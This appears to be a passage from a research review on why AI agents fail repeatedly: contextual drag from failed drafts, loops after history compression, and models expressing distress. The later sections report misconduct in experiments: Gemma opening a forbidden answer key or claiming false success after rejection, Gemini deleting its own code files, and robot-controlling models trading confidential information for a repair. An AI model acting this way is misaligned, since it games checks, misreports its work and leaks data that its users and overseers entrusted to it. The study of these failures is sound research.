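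Cheng and colleagues used eight tasks covering competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, computer code and number puzzles. They chose problems that strong open-weight models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and sampled 16 answers to each. Each model attempted the problems either with no draft or after reading one or two incorrect drafts from other runs. The researchers instructed the models to check each draft, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution.

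These are the results on ten problems from AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition:

| Model | No draft | One failed draft | Two failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.75% | 98.75% | 95.00% |
| GPT-5 | 88.75% | 88.13% | 86.25% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.75% | 67.50% | 63.13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.25% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.00% | 41.25% | 30.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.62% | 30.63% | 20.62% |
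| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88% | 17.50% | 21.25% |

With one failed draft in its context, GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its correct answers. GPT-5 lost only one answer out of 160, which could easily be chance, but it dropped more on some of the other competition sets, including from 91.07 to 84.82 percent on one. Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than 4 points with a single draft. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on mathematics because of the cost, so it is unknown how well these models resist the effect of failed drafts on other kinds of problems.

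The drafts came from three of the stronger open-weight models on each task, so GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B were reading other models' failures. A model might be worse at rejecting its own mistakes. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead produced independent answers and took the most common one, accuracy rose with the number of answers.

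Correct drafts usually improved accuracy a great deal, so the models were using what they read. The drop came from what the drafts contained rather than from the extra text alone.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, to measure how similar new attempts were to old ones. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the failed draft is (2 + 3) × 4 + 6, which makes 26. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations where the branches meet. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one into the other. Changing the last plus sign to a minus gives a tree at distance one, but the new expression makes 14, which is also wrong. A correct answer such as 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 has a different structure.

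On average, answers written after reading a failed draft were more similar to that draft than answers written without it. This remained true when the instructions no longer invited the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. Together with the lower accuracy, this similarity suggests that the models often kept the structure that had led to the wrong answer. Similarity alone isn't an error, since a good repair may change very little.

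### Telling the model that a draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with instructions that said several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. These warnings should have solved the problem if the models had merely failed to notice the errors.

The warning label often helped but rarely removed the effect. On AIME24, Qwen3-32B scored 65.00 percent with no draft, 41.25 percent with an unlabeled draft, and 48.8 percent with a labeled one. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with the label, scoring 25.0 percent instead of 43.75 percent. In the Game of 24, the label raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 41.6 percent to 74.4 percent, close to its 78.3 percent without a draft.

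On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft labeled as such than with no draft. These questions depend more on recalling a fact than on a chain of reasoning, so there is less faulty reasoning to carry over from the draft. Ruling out one option in a multiple-choice question also helps. But the science questions are also multiple-choice, and the same benefit didn't appear there.

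Even models that found the error themselves didn't always recover. Among the AIME24 runs in which GPT-OSS-20B correctly labeled the draft wrong, it solved 28.5 percent, far below its 51.88 percent without a draft. The Nemotron models recovered much more, and on some tasks did better than with no draft. These comparisons probably overstate recovery, because a model is more likely to find the error in a problem it is better at solving.

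A test result, much like the label, shows a coding agent that its attempt failed, but often not which part of its reasoning to abandon. This may be why RepairAgent could note that its previous fix had failed and then propose another that was no better.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 30 percent chance of fixing a bug on each attempt. Five independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Now suppose that each failure stays in the context and cuts the next chance by a third, so that the five chances are 30, 20, 13.3, 8.9 and 5.9 percent. The probability of at least one success falls to about 58 percent, and even an unlimited number of further attempts would raise it only to about 63 percent.

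### Whether reasoning solves the problem

Sinha and colleagues state that reasoning "fixes self-conditioning", but Cheng and colleagues found that failed attempts in the context greatly reduced reasoning models' performance. In the Game of 24, a single failed draft cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 78.5 to 43.4 percent. Both studies tested Qwen3 with its reasoning turned on, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

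The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. Both studies removed the hidden reasoning from earlier attempts before showing them to the model. In the running-sum task, that left only a total for each turn, and a wrong total contains no method for the model to imitate. Cheng and colleagues' drafts still contained a written solution, including the faulty steps.

The earlier answers also matter less in the running-sum task than in the drag experiments. All the words remain in the context, so a reasoning model can add up their numbers from the beginning. Sinha and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the earlier answers. In a separate test, DeepSeek-R1 did more than 100 such steps in a single turn, so at least some reasoning models could redo the whole sum at turn 100. The drag experiments directed the model's attention to the draft and used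 problems that most of the models couldn't reliably solve from scratch.

The instruction to check the draft caused little of the drop in score. On one competition set, Nemotron-32B scored 80.4 percent with no draft, 65.5 percent with a draft and the instruction to check it, and 67.6 percent with a draft but without that instruction. In the last case, the prompt still asked the model to consider the draft.

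Neither study compared how the same reasoning model responds to a bare wrong answer and to a full wrong solution to the same problem, a comparison that would settle the matter. Sinha and colleagues came closest by putting artificial working, some of it faulty, into the history of Gemma3 models, which still made more errors as the faults increased. However, the Gemma3 models were only told to think step by step and had not received the training that the Qwen3 reasoning models had.

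The difference in tasks is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. If it is right, the reassuring result applies poorly to coding agents, because their contexts are full of failed code, commands and explanations, which are more like Cheng and colleagues' drafts than a column of totals.

A long history may also weaken the reasoning that is supposed to protect the model. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra context makes models reason more briefly and check their work less often. It also tested adding the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that two models had produced after a long input. This improved both models' results, but it helped more when the long input was removed. So an agent deep into a run might check its work less and gain less from each check.

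### Retrying a failed program or starting again

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, gave four Qwen2.5 models programming tasks and returned the error message after each failure, allowing up to five repair attempts. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks, the models resubmitted exactly the same code in 28 percent of repair attempts.

Adnan and Kuhn then took 1,014 cases in which all five repairs had failed, counting each model's failures separately. They asked the same model for six new programs without showing it any earlier attempt, and at least one was correct in 22.4 percent of cases. This resembles contextual drag, but it overstates the advantage of starting again because the researchers had picked the tasks on which repair failed. Repair would presumably also have solved some tasks on which six new programs failed.

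The old program in the context was only part of the problem. Starting again solved 26.2 percent of the leftover tasks for the smallest model but only 15.9 percent for the largest. The largest model's leftover tasks were harder, and Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model also tends to write the same wrong program again even when it can't see its first attempt. An agent may therefore repeat a mistake because the model misunderstands the task in the same way each time.

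The error messages also gave the models little information. Most of the remaining failures were programs that ran normally but returned the wrong answer. If a thousand edits are equally plausible and the agent tests one, a failure rules out only that edit. When Adnan and Kuhn added the values that each variable had taken during the failed run, identical resubmissions fell from 28 to 8 percent. The models also solved more tasks than when they started again (299 compared with 227), though the paper's abstract gives a slightly smaller advantage. So a failed attempt is less harmful when it comes with information about why it failed.

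### Outdated test results

That information also has to describe the current code. After an agent edits a program, the context still contains the errors from earlier versions, and a model or harness can mistake one of them for a current result. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when the model receives an old failure report for a program that is already correct.

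The experiment used 27 small Python functions, each in a wrong and a correct version. The model always received the correct version and was allowed to leave it unchanged. It also received one of three texts: a fresh report about the correct version, an outdated report about the wrong version presented as current, or neutral text of the same length as a control. Each condition had 135 runs, five per function.

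Qwen2.5-14B broke the correct code in 34 of 135 attempts with an outdated report, 17 with neutral text, and 4 with a fresh report. The neutral-text result suggests that some of the damage came from giving the model irrelevant text and a chance to edit, not from the false report. After Gao and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the gap between outdated and fresh reports remained statistically significant, but the gap between the outdated report and the neutral text did not.

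With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the failure counts were 12 and 5. In all five failures with fresh reports, the model replied that the work was done but included no code, and the software counted these replies as broken programs.

One function was a cipher that replaced each letter with the one four places later in the alphabet. The original bug had shifted letters by twelve. When Qwen2.5-7B read the old report, it changed the shift from four back to twelve in all five runs, restoring the bug. The larger model didn't make this mistake but failed on other functions.

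This differs from self-conditioning, because the model had a reason to change the code. The report listed the current code as failing, and a person who trusted it might have changed the code too. In principle, the remedy is simple. The harness can record which version of the code each test result belongs to and rerun the test if the code has changed.

Gao and colleagues also give a rule for when another revision is worthwhile. Let α be the chance that a revision repairs wrong code and β the chance that it breaks correct code. On average, another revision does harm if the chance that the code is already correct is above α / (α + β). With fresh reports, the 14B model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs and broke 4 of 135 correct ones, so the threshold is about 97 percent. With neutral text it repaired 119 and broke 17, which lowers the threshold to about 88 percent.

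In another experiment, Gao and colleagues made the 7B model revise every program three times, even if it was already correct. With fresh reports, 82.0 percent of the programs were correct after the first revision but only 67.3 percent after the second. By the end, 16 percent of the runs had produced a correct program and then replaced it with an incorrect one, as some of the SWE-agent runs did. An agent that could stop after a passing test would avoid many of these failures.

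Experiments on larger projects were inconclusive. Gao and colleagues gave agents 24 bugs from nine Python projects, with either fresh or outdated test results. With Qwen2.5-14B, only 5 of 288 runs ended with a patch that the system accepted, too few to show whether outdated results made a difference.

### Evidence from agent runs

The running-sum and drag experiments had no tools or environment, so they can't show how often the same effects cause real agents to fail. Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20 percent of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (a household game).

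They judged these cases by hand from descriptions of repeated mistakes. An agent that makes the same mistake ten times would fit such a description even if the earlier mistakes did not influence the later ones. The cause could be a misunderstanding that would persist with a clean context, as when Adnan and Kuhn's larger models seemed to write the same programs again.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in runs where an agent made an error, recovered and later made another one. The agent recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type as the first, compared with 47.5 percent of those of a different type. This could simply mean that an agent able to handle a type of error once can usually handle it again. But it also fits the idea that models continue patterns, since the context in these runs contained an example of recovery and not only examples of failure.

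An agent's mistakes can also persist outside the context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments with edited histories don't separate the record of an error from its consequences. When the checkout agent adds a second discount by mistake, the edit is in both the context and the program. Deleting it from the context would remove a bad example, but the program would still charge $48.60, and the model would no longer have a record of why.

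## How losing history makes agents repeat themselves

Long-running agents routinely lose the records of their failed attempts, because their harnesses compress the history to make it fit.

### How a summary replaces the history

A harness usually compresses the history once it reaches a set size. In Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, the default is 150,000 tokens and the minimum is 50,000, according to AWS's *Compaction*. Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), waits by default until the context window is 90 percent full and, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*, can first warn the model to save notes. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes another option, in which the developer's own program requests the summary and can keep the last few turns word for word.

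The acting model often writes the summary, but Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains how to give the job to a smaller model. When the history grows too long again, the harness typically summarizes the old summary together with the new messages, so a detail that one summary leaves out is missing from all later ones unless the agent comes across it again. *Slipstream* (2026) found that when a compression error changed what an agent did, the change usually appeared within the first few steps.

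*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions that several systems give to the model writing the summary. The template from OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has sections for finished work, current work, obstacles, decisions and next steps, and calls for exact error messages. A failing test would fit under obstacles. An edit the agent tried and undid has no obvious place, because it is neither finished work nor a current obstacle. The template from Hermes, another open-source agent, suits failed edits better because it has a numbered list of actions with their outcomes. One version of ACON, a method for improving such templates, includes an instruction to replace repetitive step logs with a single phrase. That could reduce four different failed edits to "several attempts to fix the discount".

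### Loop rates with compressed histories

Chen and colleagues measured how compressing an agent's history affects loops on CodeGym. Once the history passed 4,096 tokens, their harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and used the same model to summarize everything in between. They prompted the model to keep exact values, the actions it had taken and their results.

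Qwen3-8B looped more often the earlier its history was compressed. Its loop rate was 29.0 percent with its full history, 51.0 percent when compression started at 8,192 tokens, 57.3 percent at 4,096 and 64.7 percent at 2,048. When compression started at 4,096 tokens, exact repeats rose from 6.6 to 24.8 percent of all actions, while near-duplicate calls became less common.

The effect was smaller for larger Qwen3 models. The loop rate rose from 33.3 to 42.9 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0 to 38.5 percent for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B looped about as often with summaries (43.7 percent) as without them (44.0 percent).

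When Chen and colleagues compared the same 139 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1 percent with full history to 61.9 percent with compressed history, which is 1.9 times as high. Their main comparison shows loops becoming 2.9 times as common, but it compares all full-history runs with only the compressed runs long enough to trigger compression, and long runs loop more anyway.

These limits are far below those of deployed agents; AWS's default is about 37 times 4,096 tokens. The low limit let Chen and colleagues study compression in runs that averaged only 15 steps. A deployed agent compresses its history less often, but each summary covers many more calls, so its loop rate could be higher or lower than these rates.

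Compressing an agent's history can also do little harm. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, summarizing 21 turns at a time and leaving the last ten unchanged. In four of five model setups, the share of solved tasks stayed within about three percentage points of the full-history result, and the cost usually fell by around half. In the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the share of solved tasks fell from 40.4 to 31.4 percent. These solve rates don't show how often the agents repeated themselves.

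### Removing the record of one call

A summary changes many things at once, so the higher loop rate alone doesn't show that missing records are the cause. To test this, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories from 253 tasks. Each ended after compression, just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. One version of each history included the agent's latest completed tool call and its result, and the other left them out. The researchers then sampled the next action eight times from each version.

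The agent repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples when the record was present and in 48.8 percent when it was missing. This is strong evidence that the record itself prevents immediate repeats. Without the record, the context looks much as it did just before the call, so the reasons for making the call still seem to apply.

In real runs, however, the harness would not have removed the latest call, because it always keeps the six most recent messages. Chen and colleagues therefore also examined 150 points at which an agent had repeated an earlier call. The agent repeated the call in 15.3 percent of samples with the original record in the context, and in 43.3 percent without it. Replacing the record with a single line stating the action and its result gave a rate of 17.6 percent, so a summary could preserve most of the benefit in very few words.

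A good record should still allow sensible retries, such as checking a job's status again. In a related test, the agent repeated a call in 16.5 percent of samples at points where it had looped, but in 51.7 percent at points where an earlier call had returned something different. The second rate fell to 20.6 percent when the context instead contained a prediction of the call's result, with no record that the agent had run it. The agent apparently needs a record of both the call and its result.

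### Repeating a call that is still in the context

Qwen3-8B also loops when it has its full history, so forgetting can't be the only cause. Chen and colleagues found that in 25.2 percent of runs with compressed history, the agent repeated at least one call that was still in its context word for word. In another 32.1 percent, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarized.

The 25.2 percent is close to the full-history loop rate of 29.0 percent, so most of the increase seems to come from repeats of summarized calls. Some of those may not be due to forgetting, because the summary could have mentioned the call.

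If forgetting caused the additional loops, a summary with an explicit list of past actions should prevent many of them. Chen and colleagues tried several such summaries, along with other ways of managing the history:

| What Qwen3-8B could see on CodeGym | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary with a trace of every executed call | 52.0% | 25.0% |
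| Summary with warnings about past actions | 54.0% | 24.0% |
| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% | 23.3% |
| Summary written with ACON | 46.3% | 29.3% |
| Memory that retrieves earlier history | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| Older messages dropped without a summary | 65.3% | 18.0% |

Most of these methods had only one run per task, so a difference of a few points could be chance. But none of the three action lists brought the loop rate close to 29.0 percent. Among the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite runs that triggered compression, the loop rate was 64.4 percent with a structured trace of past actions and 47.1 percent with an ordinary summary.

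A one-line record works at a single decision, but a list of such records barely helps over a whole run, partly because the small chance of repetition at each step adds up. If an agent repeated itself on 3.3 percent of its steps, nearly a third of 12-step runs would still contain a loop. The model may also leave records out of the list, or fail to find the relevant line among many others. A better list would help only with the omissions.

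### Losing track of progress

An agent can lose its place in a task even when it can look up every fact again. Min and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do errands through simulated phone, payment and other apps. The apps keep their data, so an agent that loses a contact's phone number can request it again. In the main tests, the MiniMax-M3 model both acted as the agent and wrote the summaries.

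At 590 points where compression had occurred, Min and colleagues restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the full recent history or a new summary. With the summary, the agent made about 11 more blocked or failed calls per 100 first actions. It also made about 3 more repeats of earlier calls per 100, and this difference grew at the second action. Some of these repeats were probably useful, because the researchers counted any identical call, even if the agent needed to recover information or received a new answer.

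The study also examined the last decision of each run, when the agent should have declared the task finished. An agent that fails to do this has more chances to repeat itself. At a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent declared the task finished in 44.6 percent of samples with a summary, compared with 66.6 percent with the full history and 77.2 percent when the harness dropped the oldest messages.

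Min and colleagues suggest that recent messages show an agent where it is in a task, and that repeated summarizing weakens this effect. On their 147 development tasks, dropping old messages worked about as well as summarizing them, except at the tightest limit. But on 168 separate test tasks, OpenClaw's summaries had a higher success rate than dropping messages (71.4 percent versus 63.7 percent). Most of that advantage came from the hardest tasks, where the agent presumably needed more of its older history.

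*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) doesn't fully separate forgetting from failing to use what remains. According to the paper, summaries may omit information, misstate the agent's progress, or contain information that the agent doesn't use well. It also found that agents succeeded less often, performed less consistently, and took more steps under smaller limits.

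Preserving an agent's plan may not make up for losing the rest of its history. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a Llama-3.1-70B agent on 30 ALFWorld household tasks, five times each. The agent succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs with its full history, 22.0 percent when the harness kept only the instructions and the four most recent messages, and 20.7 percent when the harness kept the plan as well. Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that removing plans from the context sharply hurts performance, but its results don't support that claim.

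Protecting the plan didn't recover any of the lost success. Mehta and Datta say they can't attribute the drop to the missing plan, since the harness had also removed observations and actions. They recommend preserving a broader record that includes the goal, important tool results and unfinished subtasks.

### Keeping or deleting a failed attempt

Keeping a failed attempt in the context can cause contextual drag, but deleting it can lead the agent to repeat it. Vending-Bench's memory test also suggested that more history isn't always better.

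The two effects may come from different parts of the record. Cheng and colleagues' drafts included the faulty reasoning, whereas the records in Chen and colleagues' tests contained a tool call and its result. Even a one-line version of those records discouraged repeats. A useful record might therefore keep the action, the result and the hypothesis the result ruled out, but omit the reasoning that led to the mistake.

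For the checkout agent, such a record could read: "Added a second discount. A customer with the status 'Member' then paid $48.60, so the existing discount already works for that status." This would discourage the agent from adding the discount again and point it to customers with a different status, without giving the model a page of faulty reasoning to continue.

None of these experiments tests the whole idea. The one-line records covered the action and its result, but most of the calls were routine steps in small puzzles rather than failed repairs. The experiments also measured only whether the agent repeated a call, not whether its next attempt was better. Min and colleagues came closer when they optimized a summary template to reduce blocked and repeated actions. With their template, if an app rejects a wrong parameter name, the summary should include the name that works. MiniMax-M3's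 success rate was 77.1 percent with this template, compared with 71.4 percent with OpenClaw's template and 85.7 percent with the full history. However, the template also contains facts about AppWorld, such as which app stores relatives' contact details, so the record of corrections may not explain the gain.

Lindenbauer and colleagues also found contrary evidence when they replaced old observations with a placeholder but kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, this agent solved 54.8 percent of tasks, compared with 53.8 percent with summaries and 53.4 percent with the full history. Keeping the old reasoning evidently didn't harm this coding agent much, although some of that reasoning may have been correct or may have repeated the missing results. Anthropic's *context editing* describes a similar method that clears old tool results but keeps the calls visible by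 default.

A direct test would take agents that have just failed to repair a bug and give them four different versions of the same history: the whole failed attempt, no record of the attempt, only the action and result, or the action and result plus the ruled-out hypothesis. Researchers would then measure how often the agents repeated the failed repair and how often they found a correct one.

A ruled-out hypothesis is the riskiest thing to record in a summary, because the summary's writer has to infer it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compression an agent can't distinguish facts established by the environment from the writer's inferences. In 29 of the 35 failed runs it analyzed, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. This doesn't prove that the entry was wrong each time, since an agent with little other information will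 often follow its summary.

The checkout agent's miscopied edit shows how such an error could happen. The edit never reached the file, so the agent never tested its idea of ignoring capital letters. If the summary records that "ignoring capital letters did not fix the discount", it wrongly rules out the correct repair. The line "edit failed: text not found, file unchanged" is just as short, and with it the agent can still try that repair.

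## Whether expressed distress drives escalation

After a failed attempt, an agent may write that it is a failure or that it faces an emergency, and this text can stay in its context along with the action and its result. Several Vending-Bench agents wrote such statements, as did the chief executive agent in Andon Labs' report. This language may only accompany a run that is failing anyway, or it may also change what the agent does next. If it changes behavior, making an agent calmer would prevent some failures. None of the evidence requires claiming that the model feels anything, and words like "distress" and "panic" refer here only to its text or its internal activity.

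### Gemini's self-condemnation and panic

Between June and early August 2025, users of Google's Gemini reported sessions in which it repeatedly expressed self-loathing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. One Reddit user had asked Gemini to fix a coding bug. After failing repeatedly, it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and the planet, and eventually to all possible and impossible universes. PC Gamer (2025) reports that it then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

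Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug". A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company had made some updates while it worked on a permanent fix, according to Windows Central (2025).

"Looping bug" fairly describes the 86 copies, since Xu and colleagues found that each copy of a sentence makes another more likely. But such a bug doesn't explain why each earlier sentence named something larger than the one before, or why Gemini was criticizing itself.

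Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes a screenshot from a June case in which Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. The deletion is consistent with that statement, but an agent might also delete failed work to start again.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes "agent panic" in a run of the game Pokémon that used a setup by the independent developer Joel Zhang. While the model simulated panic, the quality of its reasoning declined and the agent stopped using its pathfinder tool. This is closer to the failures of long-running agents, because an agent that stops using a helpful tool can stay stuck. But this is only a correlation, since whatever difficulty prompted the panicked text could also have disrupted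 the reasoning.

### The robot that could not dock

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs tested models controlling a small wheeled robot. During early development, the robot's charging dock malfunctioned while its battery was running low. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeatedly received the same instruction to redock.

Its first two reports were calm and useful. They gave the timeout error and the battery level, and recommended that a person check the dock. By the report it numbered 21, it was announcing a "kernel panic" and a total system failure. Number 23 was a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety", number 24 a play, and number 25 a musical about being stuck in a loop.

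The readings in these reports stayed at 19 percent, 14.11 volts and −0.91 amps. The agent may have copied old numbers instead of checking again, but it could also have made its attempts too quickly for the readings to change. The published trace contains the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

The agent's distressed language probably didn't affect the docking, because the dock was faulty and a calm agent would have failed too. It did make the reports less useful. A person reading the early reports would know to check the dock, but in the later ones the agent asked for an exorcism, a robot therapist and a theater critic.

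Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but it produced nothing like the musical.

The incident prompted the researchers to test models under similar pressure. They led each model to believe that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered a repair in exchange for confidential information from an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have recognized the document as confidential. GPT-5 withheld the picture but revealed where the laptop was. These results can't show that the pressure changed either model's behavior without a comparison in which a fully charged robot received the same requests.

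### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a failure with a clearer cause. During training, the model sometimes alternated between two answers in its reasoning, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, it calculated a triangle's area as 24 square centimeters but kept writing 48. It wrote in capital letters that it had typed 48 again, attributed this to a demon, and finally submitted 48.

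The cause was an error in the training data's answer key, which gave 48 for this problem, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer. Anthropic traced the 48 to a feature (a pattern of internal activity that researchers can associate with a concept) that promoted this answer. The feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had written anything distressed. The memorized answer is therefore enough to explain the alternation without the distress.

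Features associated with panic and frustration were also active during such episodes. The panic feature was also active in many other long stretches of reasoning that contained no distressed language. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes. The system card doesn't report whether suppressing these features would have changed any answers.

Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use and expects little of it outside training. The model had already found the right answer and needed no new information, unlike a coding agent stuck in a fix loop.

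### Three explanations

One explanation is that models imitate the human writing they learn from, in which people who keep failing often despair. At least Gemini's line about disgracing its family must come from human examples, since Gemini has no family. A model might also imitate what desperate people do in such writing, including cheating and giving up.

The model may also be continuing the tone of its context, much as self-conditioning leads it to continue a pattern of errors. One despairing sentence would then make the next more likely, even if nothing new had gone wrong.

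The remaining explanation is that repeated failure changes the model's internal activity, which affects both its words and its actions. If so, an agent could write calmly and still act differently because of its earlier failures. Altering that internal activity should change the agent's actions even when the text in its context stays the same.

These explanations are compatible. A model could learn a representation of desperation from human writing, activate it after several failures, and keep it active partly because of its own despairing text. Experiments can still test how much each mechanism contributes.

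### Gemma under repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured distressed language in nine models by rejecting every answer they gave. The tasks were number puzzles with no solution, factual questions, and ordinary user requests. The rejections were often as plain as "No, that's not right. Try again." Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as high.

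In the eight-turn puzzle conversations, more than 70 percent of runs with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, reached high frustration scores. Fewer than 1 percent of runs did so for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its worst responses broke down into fragments and rows of sad faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticized itself heavily but stayed coherent.

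To find out where the difference came from, Soligo and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They took frustrated responses by Gemma, cut them off partway, paraphrased them to reduce the influence of Gemma's style, and had each model write the rest. On the number puzzles, they cut some responses off after only 20 tokens, before any emotional language appeared. From there, the Gemma assistant reached high frustration in 6 percent of continuations, compared with 2 percent for Gemma before that training and none for the Qwen and OLMo assistants.

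Before assistant training, the three families expressed similar amounts of frustration, as would be expected if they were all imitating the human text they had learned from. But imitation alone doesn't explain why Gemma then became more prone to distress while Qwen and OLMo became less so. Soligo and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because they had no access to the details of Gemma's later training.

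They also found signs that models continue the tone of their context. When they cut off extremely frustrated responses 200 tokens before the end, no model consistently returned to a calm tone.

### Training Gemma to stay calm

Soligo and colleagues reduced Gemma's distress by telling it that it was naturally calm and adding encouragement to each rejection, but 10.5 percent of its responses still showed high frustration. Training it to reproduce 650 calm responses didn't help.

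Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer one over the other, worked much better. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to an impossible number puzzle. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent on average across all the tests, including those with ordinary text questions.

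The training was better at preventing a spiral than at ending one. When the trained model had to continue an extremely frustrated response, 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or higher.

The training also seems to have changed more than the model's choice of words. Soligo and colleagues estimated internal emotion from how strongly the model's middle layers favored words for anger, sadness and other emotions. In the original Gemma, the scores for negative emotions were already elevated before the first emotional word appeared. They were much lower in the trained model, even when it processed the same frustrated text. But a model that is about to write something sad will probably favor sad words internally, so these scores don't show that the internal activity affects anything besides the writing.

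The main tests measured language, and Soligo and colleagues say the tests mostly produced self-criticism rather than changes in behavior. One exception was a response in which Gemini Flash wrote that it would ignore any further messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". The trained Gemma did as well as before on mathematics, science and reasoning tests, but those tests don't include repeated rejection, so they can't show whether a calmer model would also repair more bugs after several failed attempts.

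### Rule-breaking after rejection

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether rejection also changes what Gemma 3 27B does. They gave the model up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with a false statement or quit. They ran each of the 72 scenarios three times.

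They also looked for desperation and frustration inside the model. At each layer, a model represents the text as a list of numbers, h. Researchers can average these lists over examples of desperation and subtract the average over calm examples, which gives a direction v. A probe measures how far h lies along v. Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength of the change.

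Three of the comparisons used the same measure of misbehavior:

| Change | Misbehavior without it | Misbehavior with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rejections instead of seven neutral replies | 49.2% | 64.7% |
| Steering towards desperation | 45.0% | 41.1% |
| Training on neutrally worded solutions, tested on the same seven-rejection histories | 64.7% | 48.4% |

Rejection made misbehavior more common, and nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. In one example, the model wrote in a calm tone that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now open the key.

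Across the test, the judge's rating of frustration in the model's text didn't predict misbehavior, but the internal probes did. After adjustment for the number of rejections, each standard deviation increase on either probe multiplied the odds of misbehavior by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent. This suggests that the misbehavior comes from the model's internal state rather than from the despairing words themselves.

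But seven rejections are also good evidence that the model's methods aren't working. An agent with nothing like desperation might also turn to the answer key once the permitted methods seemed hopeless. The probes could be tracking a signal of how badly the task is going that doesn't affect the decision.

Steering, the most direct test of whether distress drives escalation, didn't support a causal role. Strengthening desperation reduced misbehavior slightly, about as much as steering in a random direction did. Jhaveri and colleagues consider this weak evidence because their changes were small. Gemma may also be poorly suited to the test, since other researchers found no robust effect of hidden positive or negative states on its choices.

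The training comparison also controls for the tone of the context. A calmer model normally fills its context with calmer text, which alone could improve its behavior, so Jhaveri and colleagues gave the original and trained models identical histories written by the original. The trained model still misbehaved less, so the tone of the history can't explain the difference. But the training reduced misbehavior about as much after neutral replies, which suggests that it made the model better behaved in general.

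Two other forms of training did reduce the extra misbehavior that rejection caused. One gave the model a joyful character, and the other used invented documents that presented failure as a normal part of long efforts. Both made the model worse at correcting mistakes. The joyful version caught 24.5 percent of planted errors, compared with 40.5 percent for the original, so a more cheerful coding agent might be more likely to miss its own bugs.

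### Strengthening desperation directly

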